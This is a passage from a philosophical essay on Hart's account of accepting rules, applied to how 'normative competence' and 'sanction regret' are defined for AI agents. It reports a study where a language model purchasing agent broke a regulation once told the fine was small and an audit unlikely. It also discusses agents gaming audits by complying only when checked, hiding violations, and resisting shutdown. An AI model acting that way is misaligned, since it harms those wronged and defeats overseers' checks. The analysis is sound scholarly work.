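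Some of Hart's successors believe that nobody can accept a rule she considers immoral. Kaplan attributes this view to Neil MacCormick and Richard Holton. On Kaplan's account, they reason that accepting a rule means believing there are reasons for it, and that non-moral reasons are not good enough, so anyone who accepts a rule must believe there are moral reasons for it. Holton also points out that unthinking tradition may explain why people accept the law, but hardly anyone would give tradition as a reason for accepting it.

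Kaplan rejects the first step. On his reading of Hart, accepting a rule means treating it as a source of reasons for action, which doesn't require any reasons for having the rule. The judge can treat the ordinance as a reason to fine the defendant even if she sees no reason to have it. This reading fits the hat rule, because a churchgoer can object to a hat without any idea why it should matter. It also makes Hart's list of motives consistent with his definition, since the motives explain how people come to accept a rule and need not be their reasons for thinking it a good one.

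Psychologists usually say that a person has *internalised* a rule when it has become one of her own motives, so that she follows it without thinking about the consequences and feels guilty if she breaks it. This differs from accepting a rule, although Shapiro uses "internalised" for acceptance itself. After twenty years on the bench, the judge may feel deeply uneasy at the thought of ignoring an ordinance. A newly appointed judge could accept the same rule from her first morning without any such unease. Hart holds that feeling bound is neither necessary nor sufficient for a binding rule to exist.

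A person can even internalise a norm that conflicts with her own convictions. Allan Gibbard, an American philosopher, illustrates this in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) with Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s. Milgram's participants believed that they were giving another person increasingly severe electric shocks. Many protested and thought they should stop, but went on when the experimenter told them to. In Gibbard's terms, they accepted a norm against causing such pain but were *in the grip* of norms of politeness and cooperation. He connects accepting a norm with the position a person would take, and try to keep consistent, in an open discussion of what to do. A person can be in the grip of a norm that she would not support in such a discussion.

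The judge could find herself in the participants' position. Suppose she has concluded, and told her friends, that judges should refuse to apply the ordinance. In the courtroom, with everyone waiting for her to speak, she announces the usual fine. She accepts a norm that requires refusal but is in the grip of a norm of judicial obedience. The judge who imposes fines only for her salary, by contrast, accepts the rule in Hart's sense, because she consistently uses it to guide and criticise conduct. But if she wouldn't defend it in a frank discussion, she doesn't accept it in Gibbard's sense, which is closer to endorsement.

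### Whether acceptance makes a rule binding

People's attitude toward a rule seems a poor explanation of why anyone has to obey it. If most churchgoers believe that men ought to bare their heads, it doesn't follow that men ought to. Shapiro quotes two legal philosophers, Jules Coleman and Brian Leiter, who object that a rule can't have authority merely because people treat it as authoritative.

Shapiro replies that Hart was trying to make sense of how people who live by rules think and talk, not to explain why rules bind. Habits and threats cannot account for this thought and talk. People who habitually say "um" do not reproach themselves for saying it too rarely. A person who regarded the law only as a set of threats would feel free to break it whenever he could escape punishment, and would see no reason to criticise others for doing the same.

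In Hart's story of King Rex, the king's subjects have obeyed him for years out of habit. When he dies, his son Rex II issues a first order before anyone has had time to form a habit of obeying him. If law rested only on habit, people would have to wait to see whether the new king's orders were law. In a real monarchy the first order is law at once, because people accepted a rule of succession while the father was still alive. Their acceptance explains Rex II's legal right to give orders and gives an observer grounds for predicting that people will obey him, but it does not show that they morally ought to.

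Kaplan claims more for Hart's account. He argues that acceptance can explain the sense in which law is "normative", as long as philosophers don't demand too much of that word, and that Austin's habits and threats can't explain even that.

Another form of the objection attacks the idea that rules depend on acceptance at all. Dworkin's example is a vegetarian in a society of meat-eaters who says that a fundamental moral rule already forbids killing animals for food. She may be wrong, but her claim makes sense even though hardly anyone around her accepts such a rule. *Practice and Theory in The Concept of Law* (Adams 2021) describes the opposite problem. People generally stand back from the kerb before they cross a busy road, but no rule requires it. A parent may scold a child for standing too close, and everyone will think the scolding justified, but the reason for it is the traffic.

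In the *Postscript*, Hart conceded the objection about the vegetarian. He restricted his account to conventional rules, which people accept partly because others generally follow them, and no longer offered it as an explanation of morality. The restriction also excludes standing back from the kerb, since a speeding car is a reason to do that whatever other people do. The rule about hats in church is still a clear case of a conventional rule, as is the greeting that suppliers in some trades might expect on a purchase order. Laws enacted by a legislature can exist before anyone has followed them, but for Hart they depend on the rule of recognition, which officials have to accept.

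Adams thinks Hart had no need to retreat, because he had never offered a theory of rules and only wanted to show how a group that follows a rule differs from one whose members happen to behave alike. This reading is hard to reconcile with the *Postscript*, where Hart calls the account "my practice theory" and still defends it for conventional rules. Shapiro, unlike Adams, believes Hart was stating the conditions under which a social rule exists. On either reading, acceptance distinguishes a group that has a rule from one that merely has a habit, but it does not establish whether the rule deserves obedience.

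Hart's account allows people to accept a rule without thinking it morally right, which he considered an advantage. Dworkin, as Hart understood him, thought that a social rule exists only if there are good moral grounds for doing what it requires. Hart gave the counterexample of rules that bar people of certain colours from parks and bathing beaches. There are no such grounds for these rules, yet a society can have them, and its members can follow them, enforce them and rebuke anyone who breaks them. Some members may accept the rules even though they realise the rules are wrong, because they respect tradition or want to belong.

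## Whether the criterion assumes an outsider's attitude

People can accept a rule without approving of it, so a definition of normative competence could require acceptance without requiring anyone to hold particular moral views. The classification criterion does not require it. A follower of Hart might go further and argue that the criterion favours the bad man:

1. Normative competence consists in predicting verdicts and sanctions and adjusting to them.
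2. Someone who accepts none of a community's rules can do all of this.
3. Anyone who adjusts because of predicted sanctions takes the bad man's attitude.
4. The criterion therefore certifies an external attitude to rules as competence.

The conclusion could mean only that an agent with an external attitude can pass. This follows without any mention of the bad man, and it is a minor objection, like objecting to a driving test because someone who despises traffic laws can pass it. The conclusion could also mean that an agent needs an external attitude to pass, or at least scores better with one. This would be a serious fault, because developers who trained agents to meet the criterion would be training them not to accept rules. Only the claim about the bad man could support this stronger conclusion.

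### Whether avoiding sanctions is part of the definition

Published definitions differ on whether competence includes a motive. Wynn and colleagues first define it as the ability to discern, from interaction alone, which norms a community enforces. An anthropologist with no wish to join the community could have this ability. They later describe it as the capacity to work out a group's unspoken rules and keep to them "to avoid exclusion". Read strictly, the second definition doesn't cover a man who takes off his hat in church because the rule requires it, rather than to avoid exclusion.

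Their experiment gives a newcomer the same kind of motive. The newcomer, run by a small language model, answers difficult exam questions and can discuss them with two other models. If its message breaks a hidden rule, such as one requiring the made-up word "brimble" in place of "because", the other two answer only "No response." The newcomer's instructions encourage it to join the discussion, and its answers improve when it does. Its only reason to say "brimble" is to get help with the exam.

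Hadfield and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on AI and democracy, also describe competence as a practical ability to achieve goals by "anticipating and avoiding sanctions". The opening premise therefore describes their view fairly, but it does not fit *Full-Stack Alignment*, which says that normatively competent agents should go beyond "superficial compliance". That paper suggests looking for norms in collective behaviour that individual desires do not explain. For example, if all the buyers in a trade open their orders with a greeting that none of them enjoys typing, they are probably following a norm. An outsider could use this method too, but the paper also calls for agents to reason about which rules people could justify to one another. The charge does not apply to the paper because this is a different criterion.

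It is hard to deny that outsiders can predict verdicts and adjust to them in ordinary cases. Hart grants that the observer at the traffic light could live among the drivers without getting into trouble. An outsider might do worse with a new kind of case, where there are no past verdicts to go by.

### Sanctions as evidence and as costs

The claim about the bad man is weaker, because people can adjust to sanctions for different reasons. In *NormGym*, Li and colleagues treat sanctions as direct evidence of what the community considers impermissible. The puzzled man can use them this way. On his first visit to a church, he sees someone rebuked for wearing a hat and takes off his own. A notice at the door would have had the same effect. The bad man takes off his hat only if he would mind a rebuke more than going bareheaded.

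A person who weighs sanctions as disadvantages may still not have the bad man's attitude. Hart allows people to accept rules out of long-term self-interest, and Shapiro adds that the disposition to follow a rule and criticise others by it can be "instilled or adopted for any reason whatsoever". Many children whose parents scold them into good manners later behave well when nobody is there to scold them. Penalties in training might likewise give an AI agent a disposition that no longer depends on them. To find out whether an agent has the bad man's attitude, we have to ask what it would do now if the sanction disappeared, not how it came to follow the rule.

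AI models can differ in how much the expected penalty affects whether they obey a rule. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, asked twelve language models, acting as purchasing agents, to choose a supplier of printer toner. A state regulation required a supplier with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. When the researchers stated only the rule, Google's Gemini 3 Flash obeyed it every time. When they added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it obeyed 34 percent of the time. It obeyed every time when an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash obeyed every time, whether or not the researchers mentioned the unlikely audit and the $2,400 fine.

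The small fine equalled the saving, so breaking the rule was profitable on average unless an audit was certain. Gemini apparently treated the fine as the price of breaking the rule. But a consistent bad man would have been at least as ready to break it when nobody had mentioned a fine, unless he assumed a heavier one. Gemini seems to have treated the rule as binding until it learned the fine for a violation. If this is common, training agents to forecast sanctions could push some of them towards the bad man's attitude, since they would then have an estimate of the penalty for breaking each rule.

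### Whether the criterion is neutral

If competence means forecasting, a defender can correctly reply that the criterion is neutral. The bad man and the puzzled man can consult the same forecast, and its accuracy doesn't depend on how either man uses it.

It fails for the formal definition, ε-competence, which measures value earned net of sanctions. Where sanctions make every violation unprofitable, the puzzled man can earn as much as the bad man. Where a violation is profitable despite the sanctions, as in the court-order case, the bad man scores higher, so the stronger form of the charge is correct about this definition.

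The defender could restore neutrality by adding to the accepting agent's reward the loss for predicted wrongdoing that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed. If the loss is large enough, paying the supplier is the agent's best choice, and it is fully competent by its own reward. But this treats acceptance as a strong aversion to one's own violations. The accepting agent also criticises a rival retailer that defies a court order, which this reward does not explain. The revised definition therefore accommodates an agent much like the constrained one, but omits part of what distinguishes the accepting agent.

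Some legal scholars would not consider a bias towards the bad man a fault. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, cites Bryan Casey, Mark Lemley and others as more optimistic than he is about designing machines on Holmes's model. If the sanctions are right, a machine that cares only about sanctions will behave well. Kolt doubts that the sanctions will be right. Companies that profit from AI agents may not want to build in sanctions that could cost them business. People may also be unable to disable an agent more capable than they are, and even if they can, the threat of being disabled may not deter it.

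### Smith's impartial spectator

Hadfield and colleagues answer the charge differently, by comparing normative competence to the impartial spectator, the figure Adam Smith used to explain conscience in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*. Smith thought that people judge their own conduct by imagining how a fair and well-informed observer would see it. Hadfield and colleagues stress that this is "not mere prediction of actual censure", because the spectator considers which actions would deserve censure. A bad man would have no use for that judgment, though he might be able to work it out.

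According to the same paper, a digital version of the spectator should predict how the appropriate institutions would classify an action, predict the likelihood of punishment, and adjust the agent's behaviour "in light of the risk of punishment". But what an action deserves does not depend on that risk. Withholding the supplier's $6,000 deserves the same censure whether the chance of a complaint is 2 percent or 30 percent, yet an agent that adjusts its behaviour to the risk may withhold the money at 2 percent and pay at 30 percent.

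Smith distinguishes the love of praise from the love of praise-worthiness, and the dread of blame from the dread of blame-worthiness. He writes that a man who has done something shameful in complete secrecy still feels ashamed, because he imagines how people would look at him if they knew. Some murderers whom nobody suspected have confessed for this reason. Such a confession is extremely incompetent if competence is measured by value net of sanctions, since the murderer had almost eliminated his risk of punishment.

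Smith also thinks that wanting only approval would lead people to "the affectation of virtue, and to the concealment of vice". In his view, a person who is really fit for society must also want to be what he himself approves of in others. Such a person judges himself by the standard he applies to others, as people do when they accept a rule in Hart's sense. But Smith asks for more than Hart, because a person can accept a rule without approving of those who follow it.

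Smith's wise man does care about actual blame. In serious matters, he tries to avoid "every probable imputation of blame" as well as conduct that deserves it. But he never avoids blame by doing something he judges blameworthy. Suppose the purchasing agent wants to give a contract to a firm owned by the finance director's sister, because the firm has made the best offer. This is proper but looks bad, so the agent first gets two more quotes. Smith would approve of adjusting to the risk of punishment in this way. The agent would also be adjusting to that risk if it withheld money from a supplier because the supplier was afraid to complain, but Smith would not approve of that.

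For Smith, a high risk of blame can make a person more careful than he would otherwise need to be, but a low risk cannot excuse him from doing what he ought to do. The instruction to adjust "in light of the risk of punishment" does not include this limit, so the two passages in Hadfield and colleagues' paper are consistent only if the reader adds it.

Smith also explains why a conscientious person would pay attention to sanctions. He writes that other people's judgements matter to us to the extent that we are unsure of our own. Mathematicians, who can be certain of their proofs, often don't mind how the public receives them. Poets lack that certainty, and Racine was so upset by the lukewarm reception of his *Phèdre* that he decided to stop writing plays. A newcomer to a community is similarly unsure, and so has good reason to notice what people criticise.

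Someone who values criticism only as evidence has no reason to prevent it. Smith gives the example of a man who bribes all the judges in his lawsuit. He will win, but he can't take their decision as evidence that he was in the right. An AI agent that hides its violations, or chooses victims who won't complain, likewise prevents criticism that would be evidence about the norm. Such behaviour is good evidence that the agent treats sanctions as something to avoid rather than as information.

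A defender of prediction could still accommodate much of Smith's account. Smith says that a man who has acted well without recognition sees himself as others would see him "if they were better informed". A forecaster could estimate this by predicting how the community would classify an act if everyone knew the facts, and the chance of getting caught would not affect the estimate. This would cover the secret murderer. It would also cover Jean Calas, whom a better-informed public would have acquitted. The authorities in Toulouse executed him for murdering his son although, as Smith says, he was perfectly innocent.

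The forecast would go wrong where a community knows all the facts and is still unjust. If a town bars people of a certain colour from its bathing beach, its residents may condemn a swimmer who breaks the rule, and more information about the swimmer will not change their minds. Smith's spectator could acquit the swimmer, because it is impartial as well as informed. Smith says that praise and blame express what other people's sentiments are, while praise-worthiness and blame-worthiness express what those sentiments ought to be. He admits that a person's inner judge may waver when everybody else is against that person.

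### Compliance as a separate property

Hadfield and colleagues require normative compliance as well as competence, however unlikely punishment is. They call a competent agent "effective" and a compliant one "trustworthy". They again invoke Smith's impartial spectator, saying that their measure of compliance loosely captures it. The comparison fits compliance better than competence, because a compliant agent, like the spectator, disregards the chance of getting caught.

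The measure is *sanction regret*: the number of sanctionable acts an agent commits beyond those it would commit under the community's equilibrium policy. One way to write this is

SR(π) = E_π[Σ γ^t C(s_t, a_t)] − E_π\*[Σ γ^t C(s_t, a_t)],

where π is the agent's policy and π\* the equilibrium policy. C is 1 if the action a_t in situation s_t is impermissible and 0 if it is permissible, and E stands for the expected value. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later acts less weight. If γ is 1, sanction regret is a simple count. Sanctions do not appear in the formula, so a violation that nobody notices counts as much as one that ends in court.

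An invented case shows how compliance and competence can conflict. Suppose a violator gains 10 from a violation and loses 50 if caught. The community catches human violators 40 percent of the time, so their expected loss is 20 and people don't commit the violation. It would catch a new AI agent, which works in unfamiliar ways, only 10 percent of the time. The agent's expected loss is 5, so each violation brings an expected net gain of 5. The table compares two such agents over 20 occasions, one that always commits the violation and one that never does.

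| | Always violates | Never violates |
|---|---|---|
| Gains from violations | 200 | 0 |
| Expected cost of sanctions | 100 | 0 |
| Value earned | 100 | 0 |
| Undiscounted sanction regret | 20 | 0 |

The complier is less competent than the violator when competence is measured by value earned. If the agents face only this environment, the violator earns as much as a fully informed agent would, and the complier earns 100 less. With ε at 20, an agent must earn at least 80 to count as competent, so it must commit at least 16 violations. No agent in this community can have both zero sanction regret and ε-competence for any ε below 100.

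The example works only because the community catches the AI agent, a newcomer, less often than it catches people. A violation yields a net gain whenever the chance of getting caught is below 20 percent, since 20 percent of the sanction of 50 equals the gain of 10. If the community caught the agent as often as it catches people, each violation would lose 10, and the complier would have both the highest earnings and no regret. If it caught people as rarely as it catches the agent, they would gain by violating too, and general compliance would not be an equilibrium. The community would need heavier sanctions, or its equilibrium policy would include violations. If everyone violated on all 20 occasions, a newcomer who did the same would have a sanction regret of zero.

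A difference in how much sanctions matter to the newcomer can have the same effect as a difference in detection. Kolt's earlier paper, *Governing AI Agents* (2025), points out that AI agents do not by default value money or personal freedom, so it is unclear how fines or prison could deter them. Loss of reputation may not deter them either. Suppose the community catches the AI agent 40 percent of the time, but the agent's loss from the sanction is only 10 instead of 50. The expected loss is then 4, and each violation brings a net gain of 6. Giving AI agents human-like interests might make sanctions work, but an agent that values its own money may have a conflict of interest with its owner, and one that values its freedom may resist being shut down.

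By adding compliance, Hadfield and colleagues therefore concede the charge against the formal definition of competence but answer it for the proposal as a whole. They would not certify the violator as a suitable participant in a community. But developers who adopt both measures must decide how much earning power an agent should give up to avoid violations. In a case like this one, the agent should give up all 100 if compliance is to mean what Hadfield and colleagues say it means.

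### Whether low sanction regret is acceptance

An agent with low sanction regret conforms to the community's classifications about as well as its other members do. Conforming is one mark of acceptance, but Shapiro notes that acceptance must involve more, because the bad man conforms too. Sanction regret does not directly measure the other marks, such as criticising people who break the rule.

The bad man's sanction regret is zero wherever sanctions are strong enough, and it can be zero even where they are weak if he overestimates them. Suppose an AI agent that cares only about sanctions believes the community would catch 40 percent of its violations, when the true figure is 10 percent. It commits no violations and looks perfectly compliant. As it gathers experience, its estimate falls, and once the estimate drops below 20 percent the agent begins to violate the norm, so better forecasting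 has made it less compliant. An agent that accepted the rule could learn the same fact without changing its behaviour.

Observing agents that know they could violate a norm safely would expose the bad man but not the constrained agent. The constrained agent has no sanction regret, yet it doesn't treat the rule as a standard for anyone else. An agent can also accept a rule and have some sanction regret. Hart allows for lapses, and a person who breaks a rule but admits that others may rightly criticise her for it still accepts the rule.

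Because sanction regret compares an agent with the equilibrium policy, it also depends on how well other people behave. Suppose drivers in a town each run five red lights a year on average, and everyone agrees that this is wrong. A self-driving car that also runs five has no sanction regret, but a driver who accepts the rule would regard every such violation as a failure, including her own.

Hadfield and colleagues want more from AI agents than either of their measures captures. They say agents should take part in punishing violations, for instance by refusing to do business with a firm that flouts the law. They also want agents to see general rules as constraints on themselves and others, and to recognise that a stable order helps them achieve their own goals. This comes close to acceptance in Hart's sense, which allows self-interest as a motive. Sanction regret could cover some of these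 requirements. If a community considers it wrongful to go on trading with a firm that ignores court orders, a purchasing agent that keeps buying from the firm adds to its regret. But an agent could also drop the firm because its developers built it to avoid anything classified as wrongful.

Kolt considers it difficult enough to make AI agents follow instructions reliably, let alone see themselves as bound by a duty. He adds that even if researchers learned to measure the difference, agents tend to find shortcuts that satisfy a measure without achieving its purpose. Sanction regret is open to this problem because it includes violations that nobody notices. In the example, the community would catch about 2 of the 20 violations. An auditor who relied on the community's records would put the violator's sanction regret at 2 instead of 20, and an agent that knew which occasions the auditor would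 check could reduce the figure to zero by complying only on those.

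## Whether a community could consist only of predictors

A newcomer can predict a community's verdicts because other people are already giving them. Sanction regret and ε-competence both presuppose such verdicts, since they measure the newcomer against a community that has settled into an equilibrium. If every member only predicted what the others would treat as wrongful and adjusted to it, there might be no verdicts to predict. Hart concluded that at least some people have to accept the rules. Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast have since built an economic model of a legal order whose members care only about their own profits.

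### The judge's own decision

The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross was one of the Scandinavian realists, who thought that calling a rule "valid" sounded like ascribing a mysterious property to it. Ross, who discusses valid law at length in *On Law and Justice* (1959), wanted to explain validity in terms of something observable. As Shapiro summarises his view, a legal rule is an instruction to courts about when to use sanctions, and to call the rule valid is to predict that courts will follow it. On this view, "Buyers must pay for goods they have received" is valid law in Denmark if Danish courts will order such buyers to pay.

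Hart objected in 1959 that a judge who calls a rule valid is recognising that it meets her legal system's tests, not predicting anyone's behaviour. *Getting Real or Staying Positive*, which quotes the passage, attributes the small part that legal realism has played in philosophy since then largely to this objection.

The judge in the supplier's lawsuit could not have settled the case by predicting her own ruling. She could have tried to predict how an appeal court would rule, but the appeal judges would then have had the same problem, and the judges on the highest court have no court above them whose ruling they could predict.

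Holtermann (2016), in *A Straw Man Revisited*, argues that Hart's critique is fundamentally mistaken and that Ross should be reconsidered. One possible defence of Ross is that "valid" can be a prediction when a lawyer or a scholar says it, whatever it means in court. This defence does not answer Hart's point about judges, because the lawyer's forecast, though useful to the retailer, is about people who are doing something other than forecasting.

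### What officials must do and citizens need not

Hart set two minimum conditions for a legal system. Citizens must generally obey its laws, for whatever reason, and officials must accept its basic rules as common standards for official conduct. These basic rules include the rule of recognition and the rules for changing laws and deciding disputes. Hart admitted that a society where only officials accepted the rules might be like sheep on their way to the slaughterhouse, but he held that it would still have a legal system.

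Judges have to do more than follow the rule of recognition privately. Hart thought they also have to criticise departures from it, or the courts would no longer form a single system. Suppose one judge applies the statutes that parliament passes, another applies only those she likes, a third prefers religious teaching, and none of them thinks the others are making a mistake. A supplier with an unpaid bill couldn't tell what the law was until it knew which judge would hear the case.

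He thought that more people must accept the rules in a community that has customs but no officials. People who obey only because they fear social pressure must be a minority there, since otherwise there would be too little pressure to fear. A community of predictors would be a counterexample to this claim, and also to his claim about officials if its judges were predictors too.

### Two buyers and a seller

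Hadfield and Weingast (2011), in *What is Law?*, imagine a seller who trades with two buyers, A and B, in each period. The buyers pay in advance. Sometimes the seller can save money by performing badly, perhaps by delivering late or using cheaper packaging. A buyer who regards a delivery as wrongful gets no value from it and has lost the price. No court or police force can make the seller pay, so a buyer can only boycott the seller for a period.

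The buyers also differ on what counts as wrongful. A manufacturer that keeps no stock may have to stop production if a delivery is two days late, while another buyer wouldn't notice. Hadfield and Weingast call a buyer's private standard its *idiosyncratic logic*, and they assume that nobody else can work it out with reasonable effort. Most economic models of boycotts instead assume that everyone agrees on what cheating is.

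The model is set up so that one boycotter cannot deter the seller but two can. Suppose the price is 100, proper performance costs the seller 55, and the seller's discount factor is 0.9, which means that it values 100 in the next period as much as 90 now. The table gives its profit over two periods. (Hadfield and Weingast supply the formulas, and the figures are invented.)

| What the seller does | What follows | Calculation | Profit |
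|---|---|---|---|
| Deals honestly with both buyers | Both buy again | 45 + 45 + 0.9 × (45 + 45) | 171 |
| Cheats one buyer | One buyer boycotts | 100 + 45 + 0.9 × 45 | 185.5 |
| Cheats one buyer | Both buyers boycott | 100 + 45 | 145 |

Cheating is profitable if only the victim boycotts the seller, and loses money if both buyers do. This holds for any cost of performance between about 47 and 64. If performance cost less, cheating would save so little that a single boycott would deter the seller. If it cost more, even a joint boycott would not.

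A therefore needs B's help, but neither B nor the seller knows what A regards as cheating. Hadfield and Weingast solve this problem with a *common logic*, a public system of reasoning that sorts deliveries into wrongful and not wrongful. Their examples include the customs of a village as its elders state them, the Law Merchant (the commercial law of medieval traders) and the United States Supreme Court. In the terms used so far, a common logic is a classification institution, and it doesn't need any power to punish.

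### Why a buyer punishes for someone else's loss

B has no sympathy for A in this model, so it needs a selfish reason to join. Suppose each buyer values a proper delivery at 150 and has a 20 percent chance each period of getting a delivery it considers wrongful. Its expected profit per period is 0.8 × 150 − 100 = 20. Suppose also that the public classification agrees with the buyer about half of these wrongs. If the threat of a joint boycott prevented that half, the risk would fall to 10 percent and the expected profit would rise to 35.

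Now the seller cheats A, and A starts a boycott and announces the classification it is relying on. If B joins in the next period, it gives up a profit of 20 but can expect an extra 15 in every later period, which is worth 135 at a discount factor of 0.9. B should join, even though it has lost nothing so far.

A's decision is riskier, because A has to boycott alone for one period before it learns what B will do. Its two periods of boycotting cost 20 + 18 = 38 in present value. If B joins, the extra 15 per period starts in the third period and is worth 121.5. A should therefore begin the boycott if it thinks the chance of B joining is above about 31 percent.

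Once the seller has learned to expect joint boycotts, the buyers still need a reason to carry one out when the seller wrongs one of them. Hadfield and Weingast argue that this reason comes from the buyers' uncertainty about each other. A buyer's private standard can change, so one buyer, A, can never be sure that the public classification still suits the other, B. If B keeps buying after the seller wrongs A, A will conclude that B has lost interest in joint boycotts, and A will no longer boycott on B's behalf. The seller can then cheat them both. B therefore joins the boycott to show A that it is still willing to take part.

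In other models, such arrangements last because people punish anyone who fails to punish. Hadfield and Weingast rule this out, partly because people with private standards wouldn't agree on when punishment was due.

Everyone in this market could be Holmes's bad man. The seller avoids wrongful deliveries only because they would bring boycotts, and the buyers boycott only for the sake of later profits. Hadfield and Weingast count guilt and the reproaches of conscience as possible penalties, and remark that the word "wrongful" suggests such "internal attitudes towards law", but their result doesn't depend on these attitudes. They say A's announcement can be read as endorsing the classification, though A values only what it gains by following it.

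### Which classifications can hold a boycott together

The classification has to cover both buyers' problems, because B will not give up profits for a system that protects only A. It also has to be general enough to apply to situations nobody has described yet, since the institution can't observe the buyers' businesses. A list of past rulings alone would not tell B whether the system will help when its own unusual case comes up.

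The classification must also give one clear answer. If A and B could reasonably disagree about whether a delivery was wrongful, A wouldn't know how to interpret B's failure to boycott. B might have lost interest in the arrangement or read the rules differently. Hadfield and Weingast suggest this is why established legal systems usually have a single highest court.

They also argue for public reasoning and open hearings, where a buyer can explain why late delivery matters so much in its trade. The answer should not depend on who applies the rules, so neither buyer can offer its own private standard as the common one. The rules also have to stay stable for longer than the seller needs, because a buyer who takes a loss to join a boycott now is counting on years of protection, while the seller only has to know what counts as wrongful in the current period.

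Legal philosophers often list the same features as parts of the rule of law, and usually defend them as fair to the people the law governs. In the model, the features matter because buyers would stop punishing without them, not because they are fair.

Hadfield and Weingast point out an unpleasant consequence of this. Suppose there is a third buyer, C, but a boycott by A and B is enough to deter the seller. The classification then doesn't need to protect C. If A and B belong to an elite and C is a peasant, a delivery might count as wrongful only when the victim belongs to the elite. The supplier that was too dependent on the retailer to complain is in a position much like C's. In the model, a community of predictors has a reason to protect people only if it needs their help in punishing others.

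### How much of Hart the model keeps

Hadfield and Weingast say they look at law from an external perspective. They want to explain how legal order arises and lasts, and they leave it to philosophers to ask what reasons the law gives people who want to be guided by it. But they see themselves as continuing something Hart began. Hart argued that a society with only customary rules adapts too slowly as it becomes larger and more varied, so it also needs rules for identifying and changing its rules. Hadfield and Weingast likewise require an institution that can deliberately decide what counts as wrongful.

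They therefore keep Hart's account of what legal institutions do, but leave out the acceptance he thought those institutions require. Whether this is possible depends on how much acceptance a rule needs.

### Wanting other people to obey

The German sociologist Michael Baurmann once believed that Hart had refuted any attempt to explain law by self-interest alone. He changed his mind in *The Internal Point of View as a Rational Choice?* (2009), where he divides the internal point of view into several attitudes that a person can have separately:

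- In the *enforcement sense*, she wants other people to follow the rule.
- In the *compliance sense*, she wants to follow it herself, perhaps only if enough others do.
- In the *commitment sense*, she follows it as long as others do, even when breaking it would benefit her.
- In the *categorical sense*, she follows it whatever others do and whatever it costs.

Baurmann argues that a rule can exist if enough people want others to follow it. Suppose every retailer in a town would prefer to pay its suppliers late, but wants the other retailers to pay promptly because the suppliers might otherwise go out of business. Each retailer criticises the others when they are late and says they "ought" to pay. If this pressure makes most of them pay on time, the town has a rule about prompt payment, though no retailer wants to be bound by it.

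Self-interested people can easily have the enforcement attitude, and often the compliance attitude too. Someone who wants to play chess wants to follow its rules, since otherwise there is no game. Judges may be in a similar position. A judge who had to work out for herself which rules were law would have more work and more personal responsibility than one who applies the statutes her colleagues apply. As long as her colleagues follow the rule of recognition, she has little to gain by abandoning it.

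Baurmann also thinks Hart concluded too much from the example of the judge. A judge who applies the law only because she fears dismissal still has to understand the rule and work out what it requires, just as a devoted judge does, so she isn't predicting her own ruling. But she may not care whether her colleagues follow the rule, and may look for chances to ignore it. Under a dictatorship, a few powerful people could force every judge to treat the dictator's will as the highest law. The country would still have a legal system, even though all the judges obeyed from fear.

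This is a good objection to the step from "she is not predicting" to "she accepts". It is less damaging to Hart's wider claim, because the frightened judges have something to fear only as long as the rulers want the rule enforced. Baurmann agrees that somebody must have this attitude. Hart and Baurmann also disagree less than they seem to about judges who work for money, since Hart's account lets a judge accept the law for her salary. So Baurmann's counterexample has to be a judge who would depart from the law whenever she would gain by it.

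Treating a rule as a standard, in Hart's sense, also takes more than wanting others to obey it. Hart's gunman wants to be obeyed too, but his demand creates no obligation. If everyone in a town were a gunman towards everyone else, there would be plenty of demands and obedience, but no one would think that demands, including those made against them, can be legitimate. Baurmann's retailers say "ought" to each other, but none of them would admit that the others are right to say it.

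Baurmann accepts that self-interest may not be enough to sustain rules in practice. Breaking a rule will often be in a person's interest where people move around a lot, act anonymously or belong to groups so large that one person's conduct makes no difference. In those conditions, a rule may survive only if enough people are committed to it. He finds it hard to imagine a stable, non-dictatorial legal system in which everybody would rather break the rules, whatever the others did.

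### From reputation to commitment

The philosopher Philip Pettit also starts from self-interest, but thinks it would lead people to the internal point of view. In *Social Norms and the Internal Point of View* (2018), he imagines a society without norms, whose members are roughly equal in power and care mainly about themselves and those close to them. They depend on one another for information, such as whether the fish have returned to the river. Someone who gives false reports soon finds that others don't believe him or don't bother to tell him the truth.

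Because people talk, a liar will get a bad name even among those he has never misled. Gossip takes little effort and even benefits the gossiper. If she complains about a liar and then lies herself, she can be accused of hypocrisy, so her complaint makes her own honesty more credible. This helps to explain who punishes liars when nobody is willing to make sacrifices for the group.

At this stage people tell the truth, but they may not have noticed that nearly everyone does. Pettit describes how their attitude could then develop. They come to see that truth-telling is the general practice, and each knows that the others see this too. They *internalise* the practice, which for Pettit means that they prefer it to any realistic alternative and think badly of those who break it. They *ratify* it when they tell children and newcomers "this is how we do things here", and nobody objects to their speaking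 for everyone. People who know that others count on them to tell the truth, and who never say otherwise, have in effect committed themselves to it and given others a claim against them, much as if they had promised.

A community could keep following a norm without internalising it. Pettit's example comes from a study by the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller of drinking at an American university. Students generally drank a certain amount at parties because they expected the others to think less of them if they didn't. In fact, hardly anyone felt that disapproval, and most students thought the amount excessive and would have preferred a different norm.

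The students come close to being a community of predictors. They had a norm that affected what they did, although few of them wanted it. Pettit notes that Hart overlooked this possibility when he claimed that people who reject a customary rule must be in a minority. But the students' norm rested on a mistake about what the others thought. If they had all told each other their real opinions, they would have lost their main reason for drinking so much. Students who were better at predicting those opinions could not have kept the norm going in this way.

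People can thus come to accept norms that began in self-interest, and mistakes can sustain norms that people do not accept. Pettit's account works best for rules that benefit everybody, such as those against lying and violence. He expects people to be much slower to internalise a norm that harms them while benefiting others, so his account gives little reason to think that C, the peasant in the boycott model, would ever accept the elite's classification.

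### Artificial agents that learn to punish

Researchers have also tried to produce norms among artificial agents, whose starting motives can be known exactly. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, trained agents to forage for berries. One kind was poisonous, but its effect was delayed, so the agents had trouble discovering what had harmed them. They became better at avoiding it when eating it was taboo and other agents punished those that did.

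A second taboo, on a harmless berry, improved the agents' overall results further because it gave them more practice in punishing. The agents learned to comply only after others had learned to enforce. This order fits the idea that compliance depends on predicting sanctions, since an agent can't learn to avoid a punishment that nobody yet imposes.

The researchers decided which berries were taboo and rewarded agents for punishing those who ate them, so the agents did not have to invent the taboos or find a reason to enforce them. In Baurmann's terms, the reward gave the agents something like the enforcement attitude, but they had to learn to comply.

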